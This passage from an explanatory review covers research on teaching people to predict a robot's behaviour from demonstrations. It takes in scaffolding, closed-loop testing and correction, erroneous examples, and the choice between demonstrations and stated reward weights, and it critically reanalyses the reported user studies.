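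Selecting by stakes is much easier to scale, because many agents already calculate action values during training. Septon and colleagues applied it to a network that played Pac-Man from screen pixels. Huang and colleagues applied it to cars with continuous steering, after dividing the steering range into 200 steps. The method is still in use. *From Actions to Words* (2025), for example, uses HIGHLIGHTS as the baseline for judging written summaries.

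Recent work on selecting demonstrations by the user's beliefs has refined the method more than it has extended it to larger problems. A method described in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) chooses demonstrations one at a time to suit the user's current beliefs. In simulation, it reduced the reward a learner lost when acting on what the demonstrations had taught. The researchers had not yet compared it with existing machine-teaching methods or tried it on people. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) studies teaching with examples of mistakes, but still relies on equivalence classes and assumes that people learn by inferring rewards.

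Researchers have done even less work on comparing two agents. Saulières's survey of papers up to 2024 lists 29 on summarising policies, and only two of those select situations that show how agents differ. The warehouse manager therefore has few methods designed for choosing between two robots.

An engineer who can't run any of these algorithms can approximate them by hand. The engineer can print 20 maps and ask five colleagues to draw the route they expect the robot to take on each. These drawings replace the predictions the algorithm would have calculated, and the maps that most of the colleagues get wrong are the best candidates for the next demonstration. After the colleagues have seen one or two of the robot's actual routes, the engineer can ask them to redraw their routes on the remaining maps, because their expectations will have changed.

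## Keeping demonstrations within the observer's reach

Suppose only one of the engineer's five colleagues draws the robot's real route on a particular map. The other four could learn a lot from that map, but they may not be ready to. Lee's methods for keeping such demonstrations within reach come from research on education.

Scaffolding is the help a learner needs with tasks in Vygotsky's zone of proximal development. In a 1976 paper on tutoring, the psychologists David Wood, Jerome Bruner and Gail Ross described how a tutor can reduce how much a learner has to handle at once or do part of the task for them. Brian Reiser, an education researcher, later added that scaffolding should sometimes make the work harder, by confronting learners with something that conflicts with their beliefs.

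The engineer can't tell from these ideas which trips to show. Lee mentions that the language-learning app Duolingo tries to be more precise by aiming for questions that a user has an 81% chance of answering correctly. To apply such a rule to the robot, the engineer would need to estimate how likely an observer is to predict each trip.

### Estimating how hard a trip is to predict

Lee and colleagues base this estimate on their model of the observer's beliefs. They take the reward functions that the observer still considers possible and calculate what share of them would produce the robot's actual route. The smaller the share, the harder the route is to predict.

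An observer who has seen the two-action detour might think the penalty for mud is anywhere from 2 to 10, with every value equally likely. On the next trip, the robot drives through mud to avoid a four-action detour. The observer would predict this only if they thought the penalty was between 2 and 4. Those values make up a quarter of the range, so the estimated chance of a correct prediction is one in four.

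The same trip has an information gain of 4, which is the reciprocal of that share:

share of beliefs that predict the trip = range after ÷ range before

information gain = range before ÷ range after

This happens because the model observer drops exactly those beliefs that failed to predict the trip. In this simple model, gain and surprise are one quantity, so no trip can be both very informative and easy to predict. The teacher can only choose how big a step to take. (In Lee and colleagues' full method the match is not quite exact, because they compare the robot's route with more alternatives when they measure difficulty.)

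The measure captures how hard a trip is to predict, which may differ from how hard it is to learn from. An observer might be surprised to see the robot drive through mud, then count the squares and immediately understand why. The measure also leaves out other things that could make a trip confusing, such as a long route or a crowded map.

### Taking smaller steps

The engineer can teach the same limit on the cost of mud more gently, by first showing the robot refuse much longer detours:

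| Trip shown | Costs still possible | Share of beliefs that predict it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through mud, avoiding an eight-action detour | 2 to 8 | 6 ÷ 8 = 75% | 8 ÷ 6 = 1.33 |
| Through mud, avoiding a six-action detour | 2 to 6 | 4 ÷ 6 = 67% | 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5 |
| Through mud, avoiding a four-action detour | 2 to 4 | 2 ÷ 4 = 50% | 4 ÷ 2 = 2 |

The three gains multiply to 4, so the observer learns exactly what the single trip would have taught. This takes two extra demonstrations, but at least half of the observer's remaining beliefs predict each trip.

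The easier trips also correct the more serious mistakes. The robot incurs a penalty of 7 for driving straight through and would incur 12 for an eight-action detour, so an observer who expects that detour has a regret of 5. Someone who wrongly expects the four-action detour has a regret of only 1. People who take in only the first trip of the gentler lesson have still corrected the worst error.

Lee and colleagues' selection algorithm would not produce this lesson, although they describe it as a form of scaffolding. It picks the trip with the largest gain each time, so it would go directly to the four-action detour. To get smaller steps, the engineer has to add a limit, such as picking the most informative trip that at least half of the observer's beliefs predict. That rule would select the six-action detour and then the four-action one, each with a gain of 2. Duolingo's 81% would be too strict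 here, because even the eight-action detour falls short of it. The right figure for demonstrations is unknown and probably depends on the observer.

### Changing one thing at a time

A surprising trip is easier to understand if the observer can see what made the robot behave differently. Lee, Admoni and Simmons introduced the preference for similar, uncluttered maps for this reason in an earlier paper, *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021).

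Their program represents each map as a list of ones and zeros, each recording whether a particular object is in a particular square, and compares two maps by counting the entries that differ. Among the candidates for the next demonstration, it finds the maps most similar to the last one and picks the simplest of those. In the delivery task, the simplest map is the one with the fewest patches of mud.

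For example, the engineer might first show the robot going round a patch of mud that has a wall on one side. The next map is identical except for a second patch on the other side, which makes the detour two actions longer, so the robot drives through the mud instead. Since only the second patch is new, the observer can tell that it caused the change. A third patch in a far corner would not affect the robot's route, but observers might think it did.

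This resembles advice from variation theory, the education researcher Ference Marton's account of learning. In this theory, people notice a feature when it changes while everything else stays the same. Booth, Sharma and colleagues argued in *Revisiting Human-Robot Teaching and Learning Through the Lens of Human Concept Learning* (2022) that research on people and robots had neglected theories of how people learn concepts. The researchers used two such theories to analyse 35 papers on human-robot teaching, according to Robohub's *How to help humans understand robots*.

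Variation theory also recommends the reverse, keeping the important feature the same while changing everything else. Lee's visual rules don't provide for this. After a series of nearly identical maps, an observer may understand that the second patch mattered but think it mattered because of its location. Showing the same choice on a larger map, with the mud somewhere else, would help correct that. It would also guard against the kind of coincidence that let some people in Popowski and colleagues' study predict a feed without knowing its rule.

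In variation theory, learners meet the important features separately before dealing with several at once. Lee and colleagues designed a similar sequence for reward features. They first show trips with mud but no charging stations, then trips with charging stations but no mud, and finally trips with both. Even the first trips must involve two features, mud and the number of actions, because observers can only learn how much one feature matters relative to another. The method quickly becomes impractical as features are added, since ten features form 45 pairs and more than a thousand combinations in all.

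### Whether an easy-to-hard order helps

Lee, Admoni and Simmons tested these ideas in two online experiments in 2021, with 162 people in total. Each person learned three grid tasks: delivering a package, choosing between two goals with different rewards, and reaching a goal with or without a skateboard that reduces the penalty for each move. After watching demonstrations of a task, they drew the best route on six new maps, two easy, two medium and two hard.

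At this stage, the researchers measured difficulty without considering what the observer believed. They treated a route as hard to predict if only a small range of reward weights would produce it. This measure matched people's performance well. People were right on 89% of the easy maps, 68% of the medium ones and 36% of the hard ones, and were less confident on the harder maps.

The first experiment tested whether more informative demonstrations teach people more. Three groups of 18 people saw two or three demonstrations of each task. One group's demonstrations had low information, the second group's had medium, and the third group's had the highest possible, which are the ones Set Cover Optimal Teaching would choose. The groups were right 67%, 65% and 61% of the time, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.30). People did rate the demonstrations with the most information as less informative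 (a correlation of −0.28, p = 0.04).

Lee later wrote in his thesis that the richest demonstrations had led to the "poorest learning outcomes". The averages fit that claim, but gaps at least this large would appear by chance about three times in ten if all the lessons were equally good. With so few people in each group, the experiment can't rule out a moderate harm or benefit. It does give some reason to doubt that people learn like the exact reasoner Set Cover Optimal Teaching was designed for, since that learner would have done clearly better with the richest demonstrations.

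The second experiment, with 108 people, tested the order of demonstrations. To build an easy-to-hard lesson, the program sorted all possible demonstrations of a task (25,600 for the delivery task) by how much information they carried. It divided them into six groups and drew from every second group, so that consecutive demonstrations would not be too similar in difficulty. Some participants saw five demonstrations of each task from easy to hard, some saw them from hard to easy, and some saw only highly informative ones.

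The order of the demonstrations made almost no difference. People who went from easy to hard scored the same as those who went from hard to easy on the easy maps (89%) and the medium ones (69%). On the hard maps, the easy-to-hard group was right 34% of the time, compared with 46% for people who had seen only highly informative demonstrations (p = 0.05). People who had seen only highly informative demonstrations did slightly worse on easier maps, though not significantly, and both groups averaged 64% across all the tests. People seemed to do best on maps that resembled the ones they had studied. Lee and colleagues suggest that participants were partly imitating what they had seen instead of inferring rewards.

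This is weak evidence that order doesn't matter, because the lessons may not have had a clear order. The researchers' measure of information ignored what people had already seen, so a repeated demonstration would have counted as equally informative both times. Many demonstrations also revealed several reward weights at once, which may have made even the supposedly easy ones hard to follow. The article also describes the order inconsistently. It presents the hard-to-easy lesson as the reverse of the other one, but says that every lesson ended with the demonstrations from Set Cover Optimal Teaching. If so, only the first two or three demonstrations could have changed places.

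### Whether cleaner maps help

In the same experiment, half of the people in each group saw demonstrations with similar, simple maps. On the hard tests they were right 45% of the time, compared with 31% for the other half (p < 0.001). The maps made no detectable difference on the easy or medium tests. This is the clearest benefit in the 2021 experiments, but the comparison favoured the similar, simple maps, because the program deliberately gave the other half cluttered, dissimilar maps instead of ordinary ones. Similarity and simplicity also changed together, so the result can't show which of them helped.

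Surprisingly, people who saw the cleaner maps found the demonstrations more puzzling and more effortful. Some of their comments suggest this was because they could not go back to earlier demonstrations. When two maps were nearly identical, some people thought the robot had behaved differently on the same map. One wondered why it had quit the first time and finished the task the second time, although "it was the same". So similar maps are only useful if people can compare them. The researchers let people rewatch demonstrations in later studies. They also suggest showing two trips side by side and outlining the patch of mud that caused the robot to act differently.

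### Whether surprising demonstrations help

In 2022, Lee and colleagues tested the method of choosing demonstrations that contradict what the observer expects. They analysed results from 212 people, after excluding four who did exceptionally badly. Half saw surprising demonstrations, and the other half saw demonstrations chosen and ordered by the 2021 method. Within each half, some people were introduced to the reward features a few at a time and the rest to all of them at once. Everyone saw the same number of demonstrations, with cleaner maps, and could rewatch them.

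This time the researchers measured difficulty by the share of the observer's beliefs that would predict the robot's route. People were right on 86% of the easy maps, 71% of the medium ones and 40% of the hard ones. The measure evidently ranks tests well, but so did the cruder one from 2021, which separated them slightly more widely on a partly different set of tasks. Lee describes the newer measure as more personalised, but in this study he and his colleagues calculated it from a single assumed set of beliefs, those of someone who knows only which features raise the reward and which lower it. They did not test whether it could predict what a particular person would find hard, or whether people are right a quarter of the time when it gives them a one-in-four chance.

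The surprising demonstrations raised success on hard tests from 37% to 44% (p = 0.048) but lowered it on easy tests from 90% to 83% (p = 0.002), and made no significant difference overall. People who saw them reported more mental effort and rewatched demonstrations slightly more often.

Lee and colleagues concluded that introducing features gradually had no effect, because it made no significant difference when they averaged over both kinds of demonstration. The separate results for the four groups are more interesting:

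| Demonstrations | Reward features introduced | Easy tests | Hard tests | All tests | Median effort (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprising | A few at a time | 91% | 45% | 68% | 3 |
| Surprising | All at once | 75% | 42% | 63% | 2 |
| 2021 method | A few at a time | 88% | 35% | 66% | 2 |
| 2021 method | All at once | 91% | 39% | 67% | 2 |

The whole drop on easy tests came from the people who saw surprising demonstrations with all the features at once. They did significantly worse than each of the other three groups. Surprising demonstrations did no apparent harm when people met the features a few at a time, so scaffolding may have helped when observers had the most to take in. However, the comparison is not quite even, because the researchers kept the number of demonstrations equal by giving the group that did badly slightly less informative ones on two of the three tasks.

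Lee offers two explanations for the drop. One, from his research summary *Making AI Policies Transparent to Humans through Demonstrations* (Lee, 2024), is that he perhaps challenged people too early, without any feedback on what they had understood. The other is that people imitated the later demonstrations, which they remembered better and which resembled the hard tests. The table fits both explanations, because people who met the features gradually had an easier start but also saw more simple trips that they could later copy.

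### How much depended on one task

Lee later reanalysed both studies task by task and found that the main effects on test scores were significant only in the skateboard task:

| Comparison on hard tests | Average of three tasks | Skateboard task |
|---|---|---|
| Highly informative only, against easy to hard (2021) | 46% and 34% | 61% and 39% |
| Clean maps, against cluttered ones (2021) | 45% and 31% | 62% and 33% |
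| Surprising, against the 2021 method (2022) | 44% and 37% | 49% and 27% |

These figures imply that in the 2021 results, the gaps on the other two tasks averaged about seven points in the same direction. That is too small to detect with groups of this size, but the effect may not be limited to the skateboard task. In the 2022 results, however, the skateboard task accounts for the entire seven-point average gain, so surprising demonstrations seem to have made no difference on the hard tests of the other two tasks taken together. The skateboard task also accounts for most of the loss on easy tests, where people scored 59% after surprising demonstrations and 77% after the others.

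Lee argues that this task was harder because people had to plan the whole trip in advance. The delivery robot can decide about each patch of mud when it gets there, but a detour to fetch a skateboard is only worthwhile if enough of the trip remains. He concludes that teaching by demonstration helps most with complicated behaviour. The results fit this conclusion, but it rests on one task that he singled out after seeing them.

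The reanalysis also weakens Lee's reasonable suggestion that the extra effort came from learning from surprising demonstrations. People reported significantly more effort only in a task with coloured tiles, where their scores on hard tests did not significantly improve. Those scores did improve in the skateboard task, but the difference in effort there was not significant.

Each of these tasks had only three reward features. Lee and colleagues suggest that this may be too few for people to need a gradual introduction, and that scaffolding could matter more in tasks with many features. That may be true, but they have not tested it, and their method of introducing features becomes unwieldy in those tasks.

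More recent work tends to adopt scaffolding because of its record in education. *Training People to Reward Robots* (2025) uses increasingly complex tasks to teach people to score a robot's actions, and shows them the ideal score beside their own. It cites educational research for the view that this order works particularly well for novices. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* considers scaffolding beneficial when an agent's behaviour is complex or depends on several features. Both positions are sensible, but the experiments from 2021 and 2022 still seem to be the most direct tests of ordering an agent's demonstrations, and neither found that ordering helped people overall.

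### Planning the lesson

The evidence is stronger for making trips easy to compare than for showing them in any particular order. The engineer should therefore start by pairing up the dozen trips so that each pair differs in one respect, and show each pair side by side. Removing irrelevant mud and marking the patch that matters take almost no effort.

The engineer should also introduce mud and charging stations separately, particularly if some trips will contradict what people expect, and then show the same trade-offs on maps of different sizes, with the mud in different places, so that people don't associate the robot's behaviour with one layout.

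The colleagues' drawings can help the engineer order the demonstrations. The share of colleagues who drew the robot's real route gives an estimate of how hard a trip is to predict, and unlike Lee's measure, it doesn't depend on assumptions about what they believe. With only five colleagues the estimate is crude, but it can separate a map that four of them got right from one that nobody did. For newcomers, the engineer could begin with maps that most colleagues got right and move towards those that most got wrong. Someone who already works with the robot can skip the first few.

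The lesson should include some trips that went badly, even if the successful ones are easy to follow. In a workshop paper, Booth, Shah and colleagues warn that people who see a robot only succeed, or only fail, get a biased idea of how competent it is. If the delivery robot sometimes mistakes shadows for mud, at least one pair of trips should show it on the same dry route in sun and in shade.

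## Testing the observer and correcting misunderstandings

Even if the engineer plans a lesson carefully, some colleagues will draw the wrong conclusion from one of the trips. Suppose one of them sees the robot drive through mud to avoid a four-action detour and assumes it took a wrong turn. The next few trips combine mud with charging stations and make sense only to someone who knows roughly how large the robot's penalty for mud is. This colleague will probably misread those trips too, and if the sequence is fixed, the engineer won't find out until the final test.

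Lee and colleagues suspect that something similar happened in their 2022 study, in which people who saw surprising demonstrations did worse on easy tests. They therefore moved some of the tests into the lesson and used the answers to choose what to show next. They call this closed-loop teaching. In open-loop teaching, everyone sees the same series of demonstrations, whatever they have understood.

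Tests during a lesson reveal what the learner believes while there is still time to correct it. They may also help people learn. In psychology, the "testing effect" is the finding that people learn more when they spend part of their study time answering questions. Lee and colleagues cite a 2006 article by Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke for this effect, and other educational research for the view that people learn better when they hear about their mistakes immediately.

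### One round of the loop

The method breaks the reward function down into small facts, such as "mud costs at least as much as two actions" and "mud costs at most as much as four". A lesson covers a few related facts and goes as follows:

1. The program shows demonstrations that add one new fact at a time.
2. The learner predicts the robot's route on new maps. These look unlike the demonstrations and contain distracting objects, so copying is harder. A learner who gets them all right goes on to the next lesson.
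3. After a wrong answer, the program immediately shows how the learner's route differed from the robot's.
4. The program works out which fact the learner missed and demonstrates it on a simple map.
5. The learner takes another test on a cluttered map. If they fail, they get a correction and a new test, but no more demonstrations, until they get one right.

For example, the colleague who suspected a wrong turn thinks the robot's penalty for mud equals that of six actions, when it equals that of three. The colleague saw both the two-action detour and the drive through mud during the lesson, but dismissed the second trip.

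In the first test, the straight route takes five actions and crosses one patch of mud, while the detour takes nine actions. The colleague assumes a mud penalty of 6, which gives the straight route a total of 5 + 6 = 11, so they draw the detour. The robot's mud penalty is only 3, which gives a total of 5 + 3 = 8, so the robot goes straight.

The robot's route saves four actions by crossing the mud, so the comparison shows the colleague's missing fact, which is that crossing the mud is no worse than taking four extra actions.

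The colleague sees the two routes compared, then watches the robot drive through a single patch on an otherwise empty map to avoid another four-action detour. (The program picks this trip using the particle filter described earlier.) The colleague lowers their estimate, but only to 5, and therefore fails the next test as well:

| Test | Colleague's estimate for mud | Straight route, as the colleague sees it | Detour | Colleague's answer |
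|---|---|---|---|---|
| First test | 6 | 5 + 6 = 11 | 9 | Detour (wrong) |
| Second test | 5 | 3 + 5 = 8 | 7 | Detour (wrong) |
| Third test | 3.5 | 6 + 3.5 = 9.5 | 10 | Straight (right) |

After the second failure, the colleague gets no more demonstrations. But each correction shows the robot's real route, so it is also a demonstration, one the colleague had to predict first. The colleague moves on after the third test with an estimate that is still slightly too high but good enough to predict any trip past a single patch.

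One correct answer is weak evidence of understanding. Only two routes are sensible on these maps, so someone guessing between them would have a three-in-four chance of answering correctly at least once in two tests. The engineer could require two or three correct answers in a row.

The program can also choose too weak a fact to teach, because it infers the missing fact from the learner's mistake. Suppose the colleague had overlooked the shortest detour and drawn one with six extra actions. The comparison would then show only that the penalty for mud is at most 6. A colleague who thought the penalty was 5 could pass a test of that fact and start the next lesson without learning that it is at most 4.

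### What the loop added

Lee and colleagues recruited 206 people to test the loop and analysed results from 204, with 68 in each of three groups. The first group watched a fixed series of demonstrations. The second also took tests and saw corrections, and the third went through the full loop, with extra demonstrations and tests after mistakes. Everyone learned both the delivery task and the skateboard task, then predicted routes on six new maps for each. Counting each demonstration or test as one interaction, all three groups had a median of 11 interactions for delivery and 22 for the skateboard.

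| | Fixed series | Tests and corrections | Full loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average regret, both tasks | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Regret, delivery | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Regret, skateboard | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Usability (1–5), delivery | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.7 |
| Usability (1–5), skateboard | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.8 |

Regret was 43% lower with the full loop than with the fixed series (p = 0.027), although right-or-wrong scoring did not detect this difference. The group with tests and corrections did not differ significantly from either of the others, but it achieved about three-quarters of the full loop's reduction in regret and did as well as the full loop in the delivery task. The study therefore provides stronger evidence for the loop as a whole than for its extra demonstrations and tests.

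The full loop helped about twice as much in the harder skateboard task as in the delivery task, in line with Lee's view that teaching by demonstration helps most with complicated behaviour. It saved about 0.4 wasted actions per test with the skateboard and 0.2 in the delivery task. The raw score gains differ about sixfold, but they exaggerate the contrast because, with the reward weights rescaled as described earlier, each action lowers the score by about 0.72 in the skateboard task and only 0.21 in the delivery task.

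The comparison between groups has weaknesses too. The researchers ran the full loop first to find out how many interactions people needed, then gave the other groups that number, so they can't have assigned people to all three groups at random. The median number of interactions was the same across groups, but only the full loop gave more teaching to people who struggled. Drawing a route and studying the correction also probably takes longer than watching a demonstration, yet each counted as one interaction.

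In the skateboard task, people who got tests and corrections without further teaching rated the lesson less usable than those who watched the fixed series (p = 0.006). The rating combined questions about frustration, confusion and effort. Several people in this group asked for more demonstrations, and the researchers suggest that being told you are wrong without further help is frustrating. Lee's thesis describes the full loop as more usable in one of the tasks, but the ratings show no significant advantage, and in the skateboard task its average rating was lower than that of the fixed series. One participant in the full loop wrote, "Each time I thought I understood the best strategy I was proved wrong."

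### Explaining answers and correcting wrong ones

All the demonstrations in that study showed what the robot really does. Schoolteachers sometimes also show wrong answers and ask pupils to find the mistake. For example, pupils often think 0.34 is larger than 0.9 because it has more digits. The education researcher Bruce McLaren and his colleagues found that pupils who explained and corrected such errors did better on a delayed test than pupils who worked through the problems themselves.

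Rithika Narayan tried this with robots in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, a thesis completed in May 2025 and posted in August 2026. Narayan used the delivery and skateboard tasks and the version of Lee's lesson with tests and corrections. The three groups differed only in their tests. One group predicted the robot's route, as before. Another also wrote down their reasoning, which education researchers call self-explanation. The third saw a wrong route, explained what was wrong with it, drew the right one and explained that too.

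The wrong routes came from the most common mistakes in Lee's data. When no single wrong route was common enough, Narayan looked for different routes that pointed to the same misunderstanding, such as thinking that the penalty for mud is smaller than the penalty for two actions. The engineer could choose wrong routes from the colleagues' drawings in the same way.

Of the study's 39 participants, 14 made plain predictions, 13 explained their answers and 12 corrected wrong routes. Unlike the studies it built on, it included a second test 24 to 36 hours later, and 30 participants returned for it. The groups did not differ significantly in correct answers on either the immediate test (p = 0.53) or the delayed one (p = 0.87), and the results for regret were similar.

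From the first test to the second, the groups that explained answers or corrected wrong routes improved slightly on average in the number of correct answers, while the group that only predicted got slightly worse. Narayan presents this as better retention in the thesis's abstract, but differences this large would often arise by chance (p = 0.59 for correct answers and 0.23 for regret). Five of the 13 people who had explained their answers did not return for the second test, so those who did may have been more motivated. Narayan estimates that a larger study would need at least 20 people per group, and perhaps 40.

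The written explanations are more informative than the scores. Two coders sorted 363 of them by kind of reasoning and agreed on 78% of those they both read. Of the 25 people who wrote explanations, 15 mostly discussed the penalties and rewards of different features, and two mostly referred to earlier demonstrations. Four mainly restated the task, three mainly described how confused or confident they were, and one fitted none of these categories. The people who reasoned about penalties and rewards predicted the robot's routes better than most of the others.

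Narayan takes this as support for the assumption that people learn by inferring rewards. It contrasts with the comments in Lee's earlier study, which suggested a mixture of reward inference and imitation. But being asked for reasons may itself lead people to think about rewards, and people who write careful explanations may be more careful in general. Some participants wrote very little, or nonsense. The engineer can still use written reasons to diagnose mistakes. If a colleague draws a detour and writes "mud damages the wheels", the engineer knows to correct that assumption, which another demonstration might not change.

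### Letting observers choose examples

A program that controls the whole lesson has to guess what is confusing the learner. The colleague who thought the robot took a wrong turn could check this faster by setting up a similar map and seeing what the robot does.

*Evaluating the Role of Interactivity on Improving Transparency in Autonomous Agents* (Qian and Unhelkar, 2022) compared examples chosen by a program with examples requested by the learner. The 24 participants learned about three simulated robots. One performed rescue tasks in a fixed order of priority, one headed for the nearest odd-numbered door, and one sorted waste from a conveyor belt. Participants saw 25 examples of each robot's actions. For one robot, a program chose all the examples; for another, the participants requested them all; and for the third, they divided the 25 between the two methods as they liked. They then answered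 20 multiple-choice questions about what each robot would do.

Across all the robots and methods, people were right 75% of the time. They scored higher with a mixture than with the program's choices alone for all three robots. The gap was largest for the waste-sorting robot (90% versus 68%). But the choice of method had no significant effect overall on how well people predicted actions (p = 0.17) or understood the robots' objectives (p = 0.22). Each robot's score for each method came from only eight people, so the study could easily have missed a real difference.

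The comparison also changed both who chose the examples and how the program chose its own. When the program chose all the examples, it used the method of the earlier study of car passengers. In the mixture, it used Qian and Unhelkar's own method, which plans several examples ahead. Any advantage of the mixture might therefore come from better choices by the program. Qian and Unhelkar also say in their abstract that interaction saves time, but their results include no timings.

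The evidence on preferences is clearer. Three-quarters of participants wanted both kinds of example and wanted to set the balance themselves, and 92% rated the examples they could request as important to their learning. People who requested all their examples also did about as well as those who used the mixture, which suggests they were fairly good at spotting what they didn't know. Lee points out that everyone had to use all 25 examples. People who wrongly thought they understood might have stopped sooner if they had been allowed to.

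Observers can only ask about possibilities that occur to them. A colleague who doubts that the robot would cross mud can request a map with mud on it, but is unlikely to request a dry route in the shade without already suspecting that the robot mistakes shadows for mud. The engineer should therefore choose the trips that reveal faults and let colleagues request others to settle their own doubts.

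Asking follow-up questions may help most when an agent does something odd. In a small follow-up study described in *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models* (2023), five people read explanations of an agent's actions and could ask a language model further questions. They mostly found this unhelpful when the agent behaved as they expected, but found it helpful when the agent explored every room before rescuing anyone. Vered, Howe and colleagues (2018) also considered interaction promising in *Demand-Driven Transparency For Monitoring Intelligent Agents*, after comparing letting people choose which parts of an agent's reasoning to inspect with making them go through the parts in a set order.

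### Teaching several people at once

The engineer may have to teach five colleagues together, particularly if they are all watching a real robot. *Adaptive group machine teaching for human group inverse reinforcement learning* (Jayaraman, Steinfeld and colleagues, 2023) extends Lee's approach to groups. People in a group know different things, so a demonstration that suits one person may not suit another. The method therefore combines estimates of what each person knows into a model of the team's knowledge. *Understanding Robot Minds* (Jayaraman, Simmons and colleagues, 2024) covers groups whose members also differ in how well they learn.

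Averaging the estimates of what each person believes can hide misunderstandings. Suppose tests suggest that one colleague thinks the penalty for driving through mud is 1, another correctly thinks it is 3, and a third thinks it is 6. The average, 3.3, is close to the correct value, so a program that used it would treat the group as understanding the penalty, although two of the three are wrong. A program that kept every belief would instead show both the two-action detour, which corrects the first colleague, and the drive through mud, which corrects the third.

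This wastes some of everyone's time. When three people each watch two trips, only two of the six viewings correct a misunderstanding. Teaching each colleague separately would take only those two viewings, and a program can do this for everyone at the same time if they each have a screen. Group teaching therefore makes most sense when people have to share one robot or one teacher.

Waiting for everyone to pass a test also slows the group down. If each person has an even chance of passing each test, the average number of tests needed is two for one person working alone, but nearly four for a group of five that waits for its slowest member. The engineer could instead move on when most people have passed, and help the others afterwards.

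It is still unclear how much people gain from a lesson tailored to them, because Lee's study did not test tailoring separately from the rest of the full loop. A fairer test would give some learners the extra demonstrations that the program had chosen for someone else. If they learned as much as learners who received demonstrations chosen for them, the engineer could prepare one set for everybody.

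### When the loop is worth the time

Lee reports how many interactions people had but not how many minutes the lessons took. In the skateboard task, teaching three reward weights on a grid of 24 squares took 22 interactions, and people still made mistakes. Lee also had to calculate the best behaviour for 2,500 possible beliefs about the reward function in advance, so that the loop could choose extra demonstrations without keeping learners waiting. That would be much harder for a robot with many features or no simple map.

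The delivery results suggest that simple behaviour can be taught without the full loop. Tests with corrections led to the same regret as the full loop, and even the fixed series left people only about a quarter of an action worse off per trip. A driver beside an autonomous car has no time for a lesson, and the owner of a robot vacuum cleaner hardly needs one because they will see it work every week.

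The engineer certifying the delivery robot has a better reason to use the loop, because a misunderstanding could lead to approving an unsafe robot. It makes sense to start with one or two tests after each lesson and add more teaching only for facts that people get wrong. People who must remember the robot's behaviour for months should take another test after a day or more, since passing a test right after the lesson doesn't show they will remember it.

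The loop also needs a limit. Lee and colleagues excluded one participant who kept failing similar tests and had far more interactions than anyone else, taking this as a sign of inattention. In a workplace, repeated failure could equally mean that the tests were confusing or that the colleague had misunderstood what the coloured squares stood for. After three failures on the same fact, the engineer would do better to stop the program and ask the colleague what they are thinking.

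## Choosing between demonstrations, numbers and words

When a colleague has failed the same test three times, the engineer could simply tell them in one sentence that crossing mud is penalised as much as taking three actions. The engineer could also show them a chart of the rewards the robot expected, or a written description of how it usually behaves. Each form saves the observer a different part of the work, so the best choice depends on which part they find hard.

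### What each form leaves to the observer

Suppose the robot can reach its destination in four actions by crossing one patch of mud. Going round takes eight actions but passes a charging station. The robot goes round:

| Route | Actions | Mud | Recharging | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | −4 | −3 | 0 | −7 |
| Round | −8 | 0 | +3.5 | −4.5 |

This trip shows only that avoiding the mud and recharging are *together* worth at least four actions. Someone who only watches the trip has to work out the reason for it, and may well conclude that the robot will take a four-action detour just to avoid mud, when without the charging station it would have driven straight through.

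Someone who has the reward weights can avoid that mistake, but for every new map they have to find the two sensible routes, count the features on each and work out the total rewards.

The table shows those sums for one decision. Researchers call this reward decomposition, and usually draw it as a chart with a bar for each kind of reward the agent expects. The observer still has to work out what the robot would do in other situations, and can misread the bars because each bar's length depends on both a weight and a quantity. Here the longest bar would be for actions, although a single action has the smallest weight of the three.

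A stated trade-off puts the comparison into words: "Going round takes four more actions, but it avoids the mud and recharges the battery." *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (2020) presents a method for generating such explanations for planning agents. The method leaves out any alternative that another plan matches or beats on every count, such as a ten-action route that still crosses the mud. In the paper's user study, the explanations helped participants understand the agent's trade-offs and judge whether its decisions were appropriate, and made them more confident in doing so. But an observer can't tell from a single trade-off how much longer the detour could be before the robot would reject it.

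A written summary covers many trips at once, as in "The robot avoids mud when the detour is short and recharges when a station is close." The observer doesn't have to find the pattern, but has to guess what "short" and "close" mean and trust that the writer described the pattern correctly.

### Reward weights: the best form in one study and the worst in another

Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, planned to compare six forms of explanation. Three described the reward function: all of its weights, some of its weights, or abstractions that combine several features into one. The other three used behaviour: the agent's best and worst routes, clips of high-stakes moments selected by HIGHLIGHTS, and reward decomposition for selected moments.

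They foresaw three problems with stating all the weights. There may be too many to think about at once, the features may mean nothing to a person, and people who understand the weights may still be unable to turn them into a plan. They therefore expected descriptions of the reward function to work better in simple settings and examples of behaviour to work better in complex ones.

*An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (Sanneman and Shah, 2022) reports that stating the weights was effective whether the reward function had few features or many, so their prediction about complex settings doesn't seem to have held for the number of features. Lee describes weights as the best form in both of Sanneman and Shah's tasks, on objective and subjective measures. However, people who received all or nearly all of the reward information had a higher workload.

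Lee then compared weights with his own lessons, using 204 people in three equal groups. One group read the weights as numbers and a bar chart, the second went through the closed loop of demonstrations, tests and corrections, and the third got both. Everyone then predicted routes in the delivery and skateboard tasks. The weights stayed on screen during the tests, so nobody had to remember them.

| | Weights only | Closed loop only | Both |
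|---|---|---|---|
| Average regret, both tasks | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Regret, delivery | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Regret, skateboard | 1.07 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Self-rated understanding (1–5) | 4.21 | 3.65 | 4.19 |
| Usability (1–5) | 3.76 | 3.25 | 3.22 |

People who had only the weights predicted much worse than either of the other groups (p < 0.001). Most of the difference came from the skateboard task. Converted into wasted actions, the closed loop saved about 1.0 per trip in that task and 0.4 in the delivery task, where its advantage over weights was not quite significant (p = 0.08).

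These participants rated their understanding slightly higher for the skateboard task (4.28) than for delivery (4.15), even though they wasted more actions on it. Lee collected these ratings before the tests, when people who had only read the weights had not yet tried to use them. He warns that people who feel this confident may stop learning too early.

### Why the two results can both be right

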